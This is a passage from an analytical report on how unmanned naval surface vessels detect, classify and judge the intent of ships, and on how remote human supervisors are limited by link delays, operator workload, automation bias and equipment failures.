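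The order is not strict. An officer may conclude that a speedboat's operator intends to ram her ship without knowing the boat's name. Once she knows a contact is an enemy frigate, its legal status is mostly settled, unless the crew has surrendered. Rules of engagement set how certain she must be about what a contact is before she fires, a standard called positive identification. In Boyd's terms, finding the contact is observing, and nearly everything after that is orienting.

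### What a low mast costs

Small vessels have a short view because the Earth curves away beneath their sensors. A radar can first pick up a target at a distance of roughly

d ≈ 4.12(√h1 + √h2)

where d is in kilometres, h1 is the height of the radar antenna above the water in metres, and h2 is the height of the target. Plain geometry would give 3.57 instead of 4.12, but air bends radio waves slightly downward and adds about 15% to the range. Unusual layers of warm or damp air can change the range a good deal, so the formula gives a working average.

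| Height of radar antenna | Range to a speedboat 1 m high | Range to a warship 25 m high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 8 km | 25 km |
| 4 m | 12 km | 29 km |
| 9 m | 16 km | 33 km |
| 25 m | 25 km | 41 km |

A destroyer with its antenna at 25 metres can detect a speedboat at twice the distance of a small USV with a 4-metre mast. Since half the range means a quarter of the area, a navy would need at least four of these USVs to watch the same water. The loss is smaller against a tall warship, because the warship's height provides most of the range. By this measure, small USVs are better suited to finding frigates than to guarding a convoy against speedboats. A low mast also shortens the warning of a missile that skims the waves.

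In the earlier example of an attack boat heading for a carrier, the USV's radar detected the boat at 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres). If the boat stood 1 metre out of the water, the radar antenna would have to be about 19 metres above the water to detect it at that range, and a 24-foot craft like the Corsair cannot carry a mast that tall. The Center for Maritime Strategy makes a similar point about cameras on small USVs, and warns that bigger vessels bring harder engineering problems. A drone carrying a radar at 400 metres could detect the boat at about 87 kilometres, but the USV would then depend on the drone and the link to it.

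The horizon is also only an upper limit on the radar's detection range. A wooden skiff's echo may be too weak to detect at even half that distance.

### The sensors and what defeats them

No sensor answers all five questions, even at close range.

| Sensor | Helps most with | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Presence, course and speed | Echoes from waves and rain; reflectors that imitate a larger ship |
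| Daylight camera | Type, and at close range the name on the hull | Darkness, haze, rain and glare; disguise |
| Infrared camera | Presence and type at night | Heavy rain, warm backgrounds |
| Passive radio receiver | Type, from the radar a ship uses | Radio silence; decoys that transmit a copied signal |
| Passive sonar | Presence and type, from engine and propeller noise | Noise from other ships and from the vessel itself; recorded sounds |
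| Identification broadcasts | Identity | Silence, false entries, jamming of satellite navigation |

Radar works at long range and in the dark, but its picture is crude. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives angular resolutions of between 0.5 and 2.3 degrees for ordinary ship's radars. One degree at 10 kilometres is about 175 metres, more than the length of most destroyers. Two trawlers sailing side by side can merge into one dot that reveals little about the shape of either. Shorter radar wavelengths pick out small boats better but work less well in rain. Software can filter out wave echoes, but it also removes a small boat's echo if that echo is no stronger than a wave's.

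Cameras provide much better evidence of a ship's type, as long as the ship fills enough of the picture. Liu and colleagues list 640 by 512 pixels as typical for a thermal camera. With a 10-degree-wide field of view, that camera would show a 20-metre fishing boat at 10 kilometres as only seven pixels long. Zooming in helps, but the camera then covers less of the sea. Laser scanners measure shape to within centimetres, but their short range makes them more useful for docking.

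A passive radio receiver detects other ships' radar and radio signals without transmitting anything. Different radar models emit different pulse patterns, so the receiver can often distinguish a warship from a freighter before a camera can. The receiver gives a ship's direction but not its distance, unless two vessels compare their bearings. It cannot find a ship that has switched off its transmitters, as a warship expecting an attack might.

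The automatic identification system (AIS) broadcasts a ship's name, type, position and course by radio, mainly to prevent collisions. An unmanned vessel can use AIS to identify a contact directly, but the contact's crew controls the broadcast. Large ships must carry AIS, while many small boats need not. In a sample of camera images that *Fusing Monocular RGB Images with AIS Data* (2025) analysed, about 24% of the vessels had no AIS data.

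AIS can also mislead when the crew is honest, because it takes the ship's position from GPS, which can be jammed. An expert told a British parliamentary hearing that jamming had affected 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz in June 2026, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026). PortNews' *Windward flags 1.24m false ship-to-ship meetings in bunker compliance warning* reports that the Israeli firm Windward found that 393 of the 642 transits of the strait logged in August had never happened. On 23 November, a tanker with no track record appeared from its broadcasts to have sailed past the American blockade line, but gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) treats the ship as a fake. A USV that relied only on AIS might have searched for it.

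Combining sensors catches some of these errors. If a broadcast describes a trawler and the camera shows a tanker, one of them is wrong, and the disagreement is worth reporting. But the software first has to determine which dot, picture and broadcast belong to the same ship. *Fusing Monocular RGB Images with AIS Data* reports that when one vessel's data is missing, the software can match that vessel with another's broadcast. In a crowded strait, the software could give an attack boat that isn't broadcasting the name of the harmless trawler beside it.

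Price and the risk of capture limit which sensors a navy will put aboard. The Center for Maritime Strategy advises against putting sophisticated equipment on vessels a navy expects to lose, since an enemy could seize and study it. US Navy leaders call sensors critical to the mixed fleet they want, but GAO warns that planning one platform at a time may obscure how much the whole fleet needs a technology.

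### How well software recognizes ships

In 2025 the US Joint Staff organized a demonstration in which three USVs with cameras, infrared sensors and radar searched for boats playing attackers. The USVs detected, classified and tracked these boats with their own software, shared what they found over a radio network and moved to intercept. The exercise is good evidence that the whole sequence can work without a person interpreting the pictures, but weak evidence of reliability, because AFCEA's *The U.S. Navy Breaks New Ground With Unmanned Autonomy* gives neither error rates nor the number of harmless boats nearby.

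Academic studies have measured how accurately software identifies vessels, though mostly for merchant ships. *HullProbe* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) tested an image classifier on photographs of 26 types of vessel, and it named the right type 77.6% of the time. The number of types matters, because a navy that only needs to tell warships from other vessels has an easier task than one that must tell a fuel tanker from a chemical tanker.

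Mohammad and Younis also measured which parts of a ship the classifier relied on. They pasted parts of one ship onto another and counted how often the answer changed, after correcting for errors caused by the pasting itself. The hull accounted for about 46% of the effect, although hulls look much alike and the types differ mainly in their deck cranes, containers or pipes. When the hull matched one type and the structures above it matched another, the classifier chose the type that matched the upper structures. Its reliance on the hull could still be a problem when the camera is on a low vessel. From a camera 4 metres up, the curve of the sea hides roughly the bottom 4 or 5 metres of a ship 15 kilometres away, so the classifier would see less of the hull and the 77.6% might not hold.

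Tests in familiar surroundings can also overstate how well a system works. The detector in *Frame-to-Panorama Localization and Context-Aware Sampling for Scene-Specific Ship Detection* (2026) was trained on 220 images of one marina and scored about 95% there on a standard measure of detection. It still missed some larger vessels that were absent from its training images and some vessels in strong sun glare.

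Sonar research shows that models can perform much worse on unfamiliar ships. Researchers often cut long underwater recordings into clips of a few seconds and divide them at random between training and test sets. Clips of the same ship then end up in both sets, and a model can score well by memorizing the sound of that ship's machinery. In *UniqueShip*, Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) repeated such tests with all of a ship's clips in either the training set or the test set.

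| Collection of recordings | Accuracy when the same ships appear in training and testing | Accuracy on unseen ships |
|---|---|---|
| VTUAD | 89% | 42% |
| DeepShip | 71% | 59% |
| UniqueShip | 83% | 67% |

These tests were fairly easy because they used only four or five categories, such as tug, tanker and cargo ship, and each UniqueShip recording of a vessel contained a single ship within 2 kilometres of the microphone. *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification* (2026) reports a similar gap. Its models scored 0.63 to 0.72 out of 1 on unseen recordings, on a measure that counts both missed ships and wrong labels, while two earlier studies had reported accuracies of 94.6% and 97.5%.

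More training data would improve accuracy, but slowly. Hashemi and colleagues found that doubling the number of ships in the training set raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. At that rate, going from 67% to 90% would take about nine doublings, or more than a million ships, which is far more than the world's merchant fleet contains. Better models may well reach 90% with less data.

A model that classifies ships can become much less accurate when the sensor changes. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, trained models to sort ships in satellite radar images into cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels. The best model averaged 73% accuracy across the three types on images from the satellite it was trained on. On images from a different satellite, no model averaged more than 46%, and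 when the training and test satellites were swapped, none did better than the 33% expected from guessing. One model in the swapped test still classified about 64% of all ships correctly, because most were cargo ships and it labeled nearly everything a cargo ship, but it recognized no tankers or fishing vessels.

Ideally, software would report when a ship is unlike any it was trained on. Awais and colleagues tested this by removing one ship type from training and checking whether measures of the model's uncertainty could then identify ships of that type. When tankers were removed, the best score was 88 on one dataset and 58 on the other, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A commander could not safely assume that a USV will detect when a ship is unfamiliar.

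To identify an individual ship, software compares a new picture or recording with a library of earlier ones. In *Multi-Scale Correlation-Aware Transformer for Maritime Vessel Re-Identification* (Liu, 2025), the top match was correct 72.8% of the time on a dataset of 1,248 ships and 96.1% on one of 163 warships. The warship result is encouraging for attacks on an enemy fleet, since navies photograph each other's ships for years in peacetime. But the study's images came from websites, and a camera on a small boat in rough weather will take worse ones.

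Sound is a less reliable way to identify a ship. *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (Tyagi, 2026) reports that the top match among 40 ships was correct about 25% of the time, or 35% with two methods combined. It concludes that the results can give an analyst a shortlist but cannot identify a ship.

All of these studies used public data and fairly small models. Navies have private libraries of warship sounds and pictures, and much larger models exist, so a naval system could perform better than these figures suggest. The drop on unfamiliar ships and sensors is harder to dismiss, because an enemy can repaint a ship, cover its deck or change its machinery noise after the training data is collected.

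### Inferring intent from movement

Hostile intent means a threat of imminent force, and it can justify firing in self-defence. Few studies have measured how well a machine infers it. One of the most relevant, *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026), examines how a shore installation might spot an explosive boat disguised as ordinary traffic. Houthi attackers have used fishing boats for this, some with dummies aboard, so a camera system may correctly classify a vessel as a fishing boat and still miss the threat.

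Reifschneider's software compares the type of boat that the camera reports with the movement that radar would measure. It checks whether the boat's speed is unusual for that type and how quickly the boat is closing on the defended site. Reifschneider set the limits from a week of real American vessel traffic. To imitate attacks, he kept the first part of a real boat's track and replaced the rest with a simulated run at the target.

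For supposed pleasure boats that began a direct run within 4 nautical miles at 15 to 20 knots, the closing check flagged 94 to 95%. The speed check flagged only about 12%, since many harmless pleasure boats go that fast. Together, the checks raised false alarms in 4.9% of harmless encounters overall and 12.3% of those with pleasure boats. When the simulated boats ran in at speeds typical of fast boats of their type, the closing check gave a median of only 2.3 minutes' warning.

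The result is useful, but it covers only a small part of what officers mean by intent. The software detects a boat moving toward a fixed point in a way that similar boats rarely do. A pleasure boat racing home ahead of a storm may do the same. The simulated attackers kept a constant speed, and the test used AIS tracks instead of radar, so it left out small boats that do not broadcast. The defended site was stationary, while a convoy moves and changes course. Reifschneider recommends using the checks to decide which contacts deserve attention, not to fire without human involvement.

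Other kinds of intent leave even less evidence in a few minutes of movement. A trawler may fish normally while reporting a convoy's position to an enemy. A smuggler's tanker may behave normally for a week and then meet another ship at night to transfer oil. Analysts look for such meetings in AIS records, but GPS interference created 1.24 million false ones in the second quarter of 2026, by Windward's count. A satellite radar image is not enough by itself either, because it shows a vessel's position and shape but does not directly show its motion or intent (*HARBOR*, 2026).

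None of this shows that an officer would do better, since Reifschneider did not test people on the same task. An officer can, however, get more evidence by hailing the boat or firing a warning shot and watching the response. A USV could do some of this too, and speech software could translate a reply, but judging whether the reply was true would be harder.

### Legal status and being right by luck

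Two identical tankers can have different legal status because one is carrying fuel for an enemy navy. A legally protected fishing boat may lose that protection if its crew starts scouting for the enemy. Cameras would show no difference in either case, so a USV needs information from elsewhere and has to rely on whoever supplied it.

Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, approaches this through the philosophy of knowledge. On the traditional account, a soldier knows that someone is a civilian if she believes it, the belief is true, and she has good reason to hold it. Devitt imagines a soldier in a tank whose video feed an enemy has secretly replaced. The false feed shows civilians in front of the target, and by coincidence real civilians are there. The soldier's belief is true, and she has good reason to hold it because the feed had always been reliable,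 but she would have believed the same thing if the street had been empty.

One remedy Devitt discusses is the philosopher Robert Nozick's requirement that a belief "track" the facts, meaning that it would have been different if the facts had been different. Suppose a USV classes a tanker as neutral because its AIS broadcast gives a neutral flag. The label may be correct, but the USV would have given the same label to an enemy tanker broadcasting that flag. In the second quarter of 2026, Windward found 275 tankers broadcasting the flags of fraudulent registries. A high score on past ships does not solve this problem, because a deceiver tries to look like the ships that the software classes as neutral.

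Correctly classifying a person as a lawful target may still not settle whether to fire. Devitt recalls Paul Scharre's story about a young Afghan girl herding goats, who circled his sniper team and reported its position by radio. Scharre's team did not kill her, but a machine programmed to attack lawful targets might have.

### Rare targets and false alarms

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if what it is meant to detect is rare. A hypothetical classifier might be right 95% of the time, both on the vessels a navy is looking for and on all others.

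In the first case, the USV is in the open ocean during a war, and 20 of the 100 contacts in its area are enemy warships. The classifier flags 19 of the 20 warships and wrongly flags four (5%) of the other 80 vessels, so 19 of its 23 alarms (83%) are correct.

Now the USV is off a busy coast with 1,000 small craft, two of which are pirate boats. The classifier will probably flag both, and it will also flag 5% of the 998 harmless boats, or about 50. Although the software is as accurate as before, only about two of its 52 alarms are true, so an officer who trusted each alarm would be wrong about 24 times out of 25.

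In general, if p is the share of contacts that are real targets, then

share of alarms that are true = 0.95p / (0.95p + 0.05(1 − p))

The classifier would have to recognize 99.8% of harmless boats as harmless for half of its alarms off the busy coast to be true. The best published results for ships do not suggest that classifiers are close to this, and Reifschneider's checks wrongly flagged 12.3% of encounters with pleasure boats.

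A second look helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first look's. If a drone inspects each of the 52 flagged boats with software that is also right 95% of the time, about four alarms remain, of which nearly two are true. But the second look adds little if both systems make the same mistakes, such as classifying a fishing net on deck as a boarding ladder. A different kind of evidence, such as a reply by radio, helps more than another picture.

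The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. Fifty false alarms waste 50 flights if a drone is sent to check each one, but they would kill many fishermen if a missile were fired at each. Even in the open ocean, where 83% of flagged ships are enemy warships, four of the 23 flagged are not, so a flag is poor grounds for firing without further checks.

A commander can also raise p by keeping the USV away from fishing grounds and shipping lanes, so that a larger share of the alarms will be true. This is much less useful for a piracy patrol, which has to go where the merchant ships and fishing boats are.

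### What each mission demands

Intelligence collection requires the least of a vessel, since a report of an unknown fast boat is already useful and analysts can correct it later. In air and missile defence, identifying the type of object is usually enough, because few harmless objects fly at 600 knots just above the waves. For an aircraft that may have people aboard, intent also matters.

To attack a ship, an unmanned vessel must know more than the target's type. Several navies sail the same classes of frigate, so it has to establish at least whose ship it has found. For a strike on a fixed target ashore, the vessel may need to know little beyond its own position, because people have already answered the other questions about the target, correctly or not. An escort has to judge a contact's intent within minutes. Piracy patrols and blockades usually require the vessel to know still more, since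 armed men in a skiff may be fishermen protecting themselves, and a tanker's appearance does not reveal who owns its cargo.

| Mission | Highest question | What usually supplies the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence collection | Is something there? | The vessel's own sensors |
| Air and missile defence | What type is it? For aircraft that may carry people, what does it intend? | Speed, height and course on radar |
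| Attack on ships | Which ship is it, or at least whose? | Cameras, radio receivers and a library of warships |
| Escort | What does it intend? | Movement and the response to warnings |
| Strike on land | What is its legal status? | People who choose the target before launch |
| Piracy patrol | What is its legal status? | Behaviour, followed by a close look or a boarding |
| Blockade | What is its legal status? | Papers, cargo and destination |

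## How people supervise a vessel from a distance

When the software on an unmanned vessel cannot identify a contact, it can send the evidence to a person, who may be on the other side of the world. The US Navy tried this in 2015 with a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that can hit land targets about 1,000 miles away. Shephard's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting* describes how the missile took a photograph, sent it to a fleet headquarters by satellite and began to circle. Controllers in Bahrain then gave it a new aim point on an island off California, and it dived onto the target (Aerospace Testing International, 2015).

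The test was easier than a war would be. Only one real missile was fired, and it came down on an American range. A computer simulated the rest of the salvo. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* reports that in October 2026 Admiral Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations, said unmanned systems may have succeeded on land in Ukraine, but repeating that success across 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific would be harder.

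### From the sensor to the officer and back

In the earlier example, an unmanned vessel ahead of a carrier detects a small craft closing at 30 knots, and an officer on a destroyer has 16 minutes to approve or refuse a shot. The vessel must first send her a description of the craft. A line of text giving its position, course, speed and the software's label takes almost no time to send. A single 640 by 512 pixel thermal image contains about 2.6 million bits, so sending it over a link that carries 64,000 bits a second takes 41 seconds. Compressing the image to a tenth of its size cuts this to four seconds but discards fine detail, which matters because a distant boat may be only a few pixels long.

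The capacity of the link affects whether a person or the software interprets what the vessel detects. An officer who receives only text can accept or reject the software's label but has nothing to check it against.

Direct radio has roughly the same horizon as radar, so a vessel with a 4-metre mast can reach a destroyer's 25-metre antenna from about 29 kilometres away. Beyond that range, a drone or satellite has to relay the signal. A satellite in geostationary orbit is about 36,000 kilometres up, which adds a quarter of a second each way. During the half-second round trip, a boat at 30 knots moves 8 metres. This delay matters when an operator is steering by hand through a harbour, but it makes hardly any difference to approving a missile launch.

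The longest delays usually come from people. The officer may be busy with another vessel, and when she turns to this one, she has to work out what it has been doing. If she then takes a minute to decide, the target craft moves another half nautical mile, and the vessel must find it again before firing.

| Step | What adds delay | What can fail | What reveals the vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor forms a picture | Waiting for a clear view | Power, cooling, glare | Radar pulses |
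| The vessel sends it | A large picture on a slow link | Jamming, a faulty encryption key | The transmission |
| A drone or satellite relays it | Distance, other users | Loss of the relay | A drone circling nearby |
| An officer judges it | Other vessels, catching up | Distraction, a confusing screen | Replies to her requests for more pictures |
| The order returns | Repeated attempts | Jamming near the vessel | An automatic acknowledgement |

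If the picture takes 41 seconds and the officer is busy for two minutes, needs another minute to catch up and spends three minutes hailing the craft, she has about nine minutes left. The missile crosses the same distance in 48 seconds, so the picture alone would use up nearly all her time.

Sending pictures also helps an enemy find the vessel, because the enemy can locate the source of a transmission by measuring its direction from two receivers. Panter and Falcone (2022), in *Feedback Loops and Fundamental Flaws in Autonomous Warships*, expect unmanned vessels to transmit persistently, since they must report on their own machinery as well as on what they detect. A navy can reduce the risk with short bursts or narrow beams, but if a vessel transmits only once an hour, its supervisor may be looking at a picture that is up to an hour old.

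A vessel that keeps radio silence can still receive orders. Its commander can broadcast a recall order, but she cannot know whether it arrived or see what the vessel is about to attack. She therefore keeps some ability to stop the mission but lacks most of the information she would need to decide whether to stop it.

### When the link fails

The software has to detect when it has lost contact, and a timer is a simple way to do this. If no message arrives for, say, ten minutes, the vessel follows orders written before it sailed, which can be to wait, go home or carry on. A short timer lets an enemy disrupt the mission with brief jamming, while a long one leaves the vessel acting on old information.

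Waiting gives a lost link time to recover, and a vessel with a spare radio, like Seahawk, can try another path. But a stationary vessel is easy to find and perhaps to capture. Going home protects the equipment and avoids a mistaken attack, but it leaves a gap that an enemy can create whenever it likes by jamming. Carrying on prevents this, but the vessel then relies on a judgment its commander made earlier, and the situation may have changed since.

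| Mission | Most tolerable response | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence collection | Carry on recording in silence | The report arrives late |
| Air and missile defence | Carry on, if a commander has authorized automatic fire | Nobody can correct a wrong label |
| Attack on ships | Carry on against a recently identified ship; otherwise go home | The target moves and traffic changes |
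| Strike on land | Carry on against a fixed target | Nobody can call off the attack |
| Blockade | Follow the suspect ship and wait | It may reach port first |
| Piracy patrol | Keep watching and wait | Help may come too late |
| Escort | Stay with the convoy and hold fire | An attacker may get through |

A navy can set different rules for sailing and firing. An escort vessel that loses its link could keep its place in the convoy and sound its horn at approaching boats, but not fire. The Navy's budget language for its large unmanned vessels implies a similar division, since it prohibits engagements without a remote operator's deliberate action but does not require the ship to stop sailing.

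The controlling ship may also sink while the unmanned vessel's radio still works. Another ship can take over only if it has the right encryption keys, a recent account of the mission and a commander with the legal authority to give the orders. These arrangements need to be in place before combat begins.

An enemy who learns the lost-link rules can exploit them. If jamming sends every vessel home, the enemy can easily clear an area. If jamming makes the vessels fire more freely, the enemy could jam them beside a ferry route and wait for a mistake. Navies have good reason to keep the rules secret and vary them between missions, although secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge how much a human still controls.

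### How many vessels one person can watch

Navies want each operator to supervise several vessels, partly to reduce the number of operators aboard ship. MarineLink notes that each one needs a bunk and meals and adds to the administrative work. But an operator who supervises several vessels must divide their attention among them.

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compares earlier experiments, mostly with simulated drones and missiles. It divides the work into keeping the craft stable, navigating and managing the mission. Every study had automated the task of keeping the craft stable. One operator could handle one or two drones when software gave limited help with navigation and the mission, four or five when it automated some navigation and proposed actions for approval, and eight to twelve when it did all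 the navigating.

The figure of twelve came from Cummings and Guerlain's 2007 study of operators retargeting Tomahawks in flight. The simulated missiles flew and navigated by themselves, and the operators managed only the mission, by matching missiles to targets. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues estimated that the software proposed an action and carried it out if the operator approved. The simulations also had a built-in chat program. Cummings explains in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* that researchers used it to question operators during the task, which let them measure awareness and workload without stopping the simulation.

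The figure of twelve for Tomahawk missiles is a poor guide to how many patrol vessels one person can supervise. A Tomahawk flies one way and soon runs out of fuel, so its operator has little to do beyond choosing its target. A patrol vessel may spend weeks among other ships, any of which may need a radio call or a closer look. Most of the earlier studies also relied on an expert's opinion that the operator was doing well enough. When Cummings and her colleagues accounted for missed targets and delays in another drone simulation, the best number was two to four drones per operator, and performance fell markedly beyond about five.

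A simple formula, which researchers call "fan-out", shows why the number falls so quickly:

n = N / I + 1

Here n is the number of vessels one person can manage, N is how long each vessel can run safely without attention, and I is how long it needs attention each time. If each vessel can run alone for 12 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, one person can manage seven. If the operator also needs 2 minutes to remember what each vessel was doing, I becomes 4 and n falls to four.

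Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that accounting for the time vehicles wait for an operator's attention cut the predicted number of vehicles one operator could supervise by up to 67%. The largest cause was the operator's loss of situational awareness. The prediction fell by 36% even when the software acted by itself unless the operator vetoed it, since the operator still needed time to understand the decision.

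In experiments, operators had problems supervising as few as two unmanned boats. Osga, McWilliams and colleagues (2013), in *Unmanned Surface Vehicle Human-Computer Interface for Amphibious Operations*, put 32 US Navy sailors through a simulated mission in which they had to follow a route, report contacts, answer alarms and avoid collisions. With the existing control screen, sailors who ran one boat took the correct action 86% of the time, and those who ran two, 65%. Correct responses to possible collisions fell from 83% to 50%, and to alarms from 58% to 33%.

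Osga and colleagues then redesigned the interface, putting the forward video where operators looked most, adding spoken alarms and replacing most of the mouse clicks with a game controller. Sailors supervising two boats with the final version responded correctly to 95% of alarms and 89% of all tasks, so the redesign more than offset the added difficulty of a second boat.

When an obstacle appeared on the video but not on the radar, sailors using the new screen still failed half the time, though they made no errors when both sensors showed it. Two participants reported seeing the other boat before they hit it but took no action because the radar did not confirm it. A lack of information is therefore unlikely to explain this mistake. Each group had only four to ten sailors, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

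The US Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, is trying to make giving orders faster. Early in 2026 it announced a $100 million prize for software that turns plain-language orders into tasks for many vehicles. Strachan, in *Team Players* (2026), explains the idea as a response to the limits of human attention, which matter more as fleets grow. He also warns that language models fill gaps in an order with assumptions. For example, an officer who says "keep that trawler away from the convoy" may want a radio warning, and the software must not interpret the order as a call for a missile strike. Even perfect translation would save time only on giving orders, and Cummings and Mitchell's results suggest that operators spend much of their time regaining awareness of the situation.

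### Whether the supervisor adds judgment

A supervisor is useful only if she sometimes correctly disagrees with the machine. Automation bias makes this less likely because it can lead people to follow bad advice, or to miss a problem because the software raised no alarm. The two sailors who waited for the radar to confirm what they could see made the second kind of error.

Cummings and Guerlain tested the first kind in an early study for the Tomahawk's control screen, reported in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*. They trained 64 students for about an hour and a half, then gave each a printed table of missiles in flight and their targets and asked them to pick a missile to divert to a newly appeared target. In one trial, the table also ranked three candidates with icons, as a computer would. For half the students, the spoken briefing included intelligence that the ranking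 could not account for, which made the computer's recommendation wrong.

The icons made the students significantly faster but not significantly more accurate, and the students gave more wrong answers when the recommendation was wrong. In response, Cummings and Guerlain divided the task so that software would apply fixed rules to exclude missiles that lacked the fuel or the right warhead, and the operator would choose among the rest without a recommendation. This keeps the computer's speed for the step where there is little to dispute, but it assumes that the operator has time to choose.

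*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds, each person saw ten partly hidden aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds each. They gave an answer, and in most rounds then received advice attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and it varied at random whether the advice was right. Participants could then change their answer.

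Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people who knew the least about AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from an algorithm. The figure was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. Participants also changed their answers more often when the task was harder or when the survey described the adviser as well tested.

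These figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they do not directly measure mistaken trust. The participants also had good reason to take advice, because they were nearly guessing. In the unhurried practice rounds they correctly identified 2.65 of 5 aircraft on average, and guessing would have given 2.5. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how an untrained person would act in front of the screen than of how a trained officer would.

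Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) addressed this problem in *What is Human in Judgment?* by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and comparing them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier survey. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and the comparison group in 9.0%. Because the advice was right in about half of those trials, the risk of following it when it was wrong was higher. A model that adjusted for differences in age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI estimated this risk at 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

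The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between them. This is good evidence that people can learn to adjust their trust, but weaker evidence that West Point's training causes the difference. The cadets also differ from other students in who applies and who gets in, and AI became much more familiar in the three years between the surveys.

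Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. These numbers probably overstate distrust. The trial counts roughly match the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so they apparently include people who kept a first answer that was already right.

In both experiments, people answered before they saw the advice, which protects their independence. An officer at a real screen usually sees the software's label first. The advice was also wrong about half the time, while a system that navies would buy should be wrong much less often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind when an aid is consistently accurate, so an officer who has seen years of correct labels may be poorly prepared for the first wrong one.

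Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report that operators in one simulation performed worse under heavy workload than under light workload, when they did well regardless of how much the software helped them. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that how a system's screens and controls are designed contributes to automation bias, even among highly trained pilots.

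A supervisor's value also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose software labels 100 contacts as enemy ships and is wrong about five. An officer who catches three of the five but also rejects five correct labels reduces mistaken attacks from five to two and lets five enemy ships go. She is less accurate overall than the software, with seven errors instead of five. A navy should still want her in waters full of civilian traffic, but it might not in a fight against incoming missiles.

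### A veto needs time

For an officer on the loop, who has only a veto, a moment's distraction can be enough to let the vessel fire.

The US Army's Patriot air defence system, which gave its operators about 15 seconds to veto each engagement, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. According to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, the displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators admitted they lacked training on such a complex system. An officer who needs 20 seconds to find a track on the screen and check it against a list of friendly flights cannot make an informed veto in 15, however good her judgment is.

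Better training and displays might have cut that 20 seconds to 10 and made the veto useful, but they could not make it useful in every case. If several alarms arrive at once, the officer may spend all 15 seconds on the first. This is more likely when the officer supervises several vessels. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell found automation bias among operators of several drones who had only a veto.

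Requiring approval for each action is not always better than giving operators only a veto. In experiments by Ruff and colleagues, described in a review by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, operators of up to four drones performed better and understood the situation better when they had to approve each action. But more vehicles require more approvals, and Cummings and Mitchell found that operators scheduling high-level tasks for several drones could do better with only a veto. In another study covered by the review, operators got into the habit of approving proposals that were usually correct, and the drones then destroyed more objects that were not targets.

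A navy can preserve some human judgment over the use of weapons by having officers make decisions earlier, as it does with the automatic settings on Aegis ships. An officer who cannot assess each missile in 15 seconds can still decide an hour beforehand whether to switch on automatic fire, and she can switch it off if friendly aircraft are due.

### Losing sensors before missiles

Supervision also depends on pumps, generators and cables. Panter, a former US Navy officer, and Falcone, then chief engineer of a warship, begin with the Mayflower, an unmanned research ship that crossed the Atlantic in 2022. Its sensors and software worked well, but it had electrical trouble. An earlier attempt had ended when a metal coupling on the generator broke.

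A sailor can hear an odd noise in a diesel engine or notice water in the fuel. On an unmanned vessel, computers have to monitor the engine, and they run on electricity the engine generates. If weeds clog the cooling intake, the electronics may overheat, and the people ashore may then lose both the warning and the means to respond. A power failure may also force the vessel to load a new encryption key, and nobody is aboard to try again if the key does not load.

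Panter and Falcone argue that unmanned vessels will fail sooner than crewed ships with equally good equipment. When they wrote, the Navy planned to use medium unmanned vessels mainly as forward sensors, while crewed destroyers and large unmanned vessels carried the missiles. Enemy attacks would widen the difference, because the sensor vessels transmit often, which makes them the easiest to find. A fleet would then lose its ability to find targets while it still had many missiles.

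A hypothetical calculation shows how fast this could happen. If failures come at random and M is the average time before one disables a ship, the share still working after time t is

e^(−t/M)

Suppose M is 1,000 hours for each of ten unmanned sensor vessels and 5,000 hours for each of ten crewed missile ships. After 30 days without outside repairs, about five sensor vessels and nearly nine missile ships would still be working.

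Panter and Falcone think this would push commanders to fire early. In a crisis, a captain whose view of the sea is shrinking may treat an ambiguous contact as an attacker, or strike first while she can still find the enemy. Once war has begun, she may fire at poor targets because she doesn't expect better information later. A human would still give the order to fire, but the condition of the machines would make her feel she had less time to wait.

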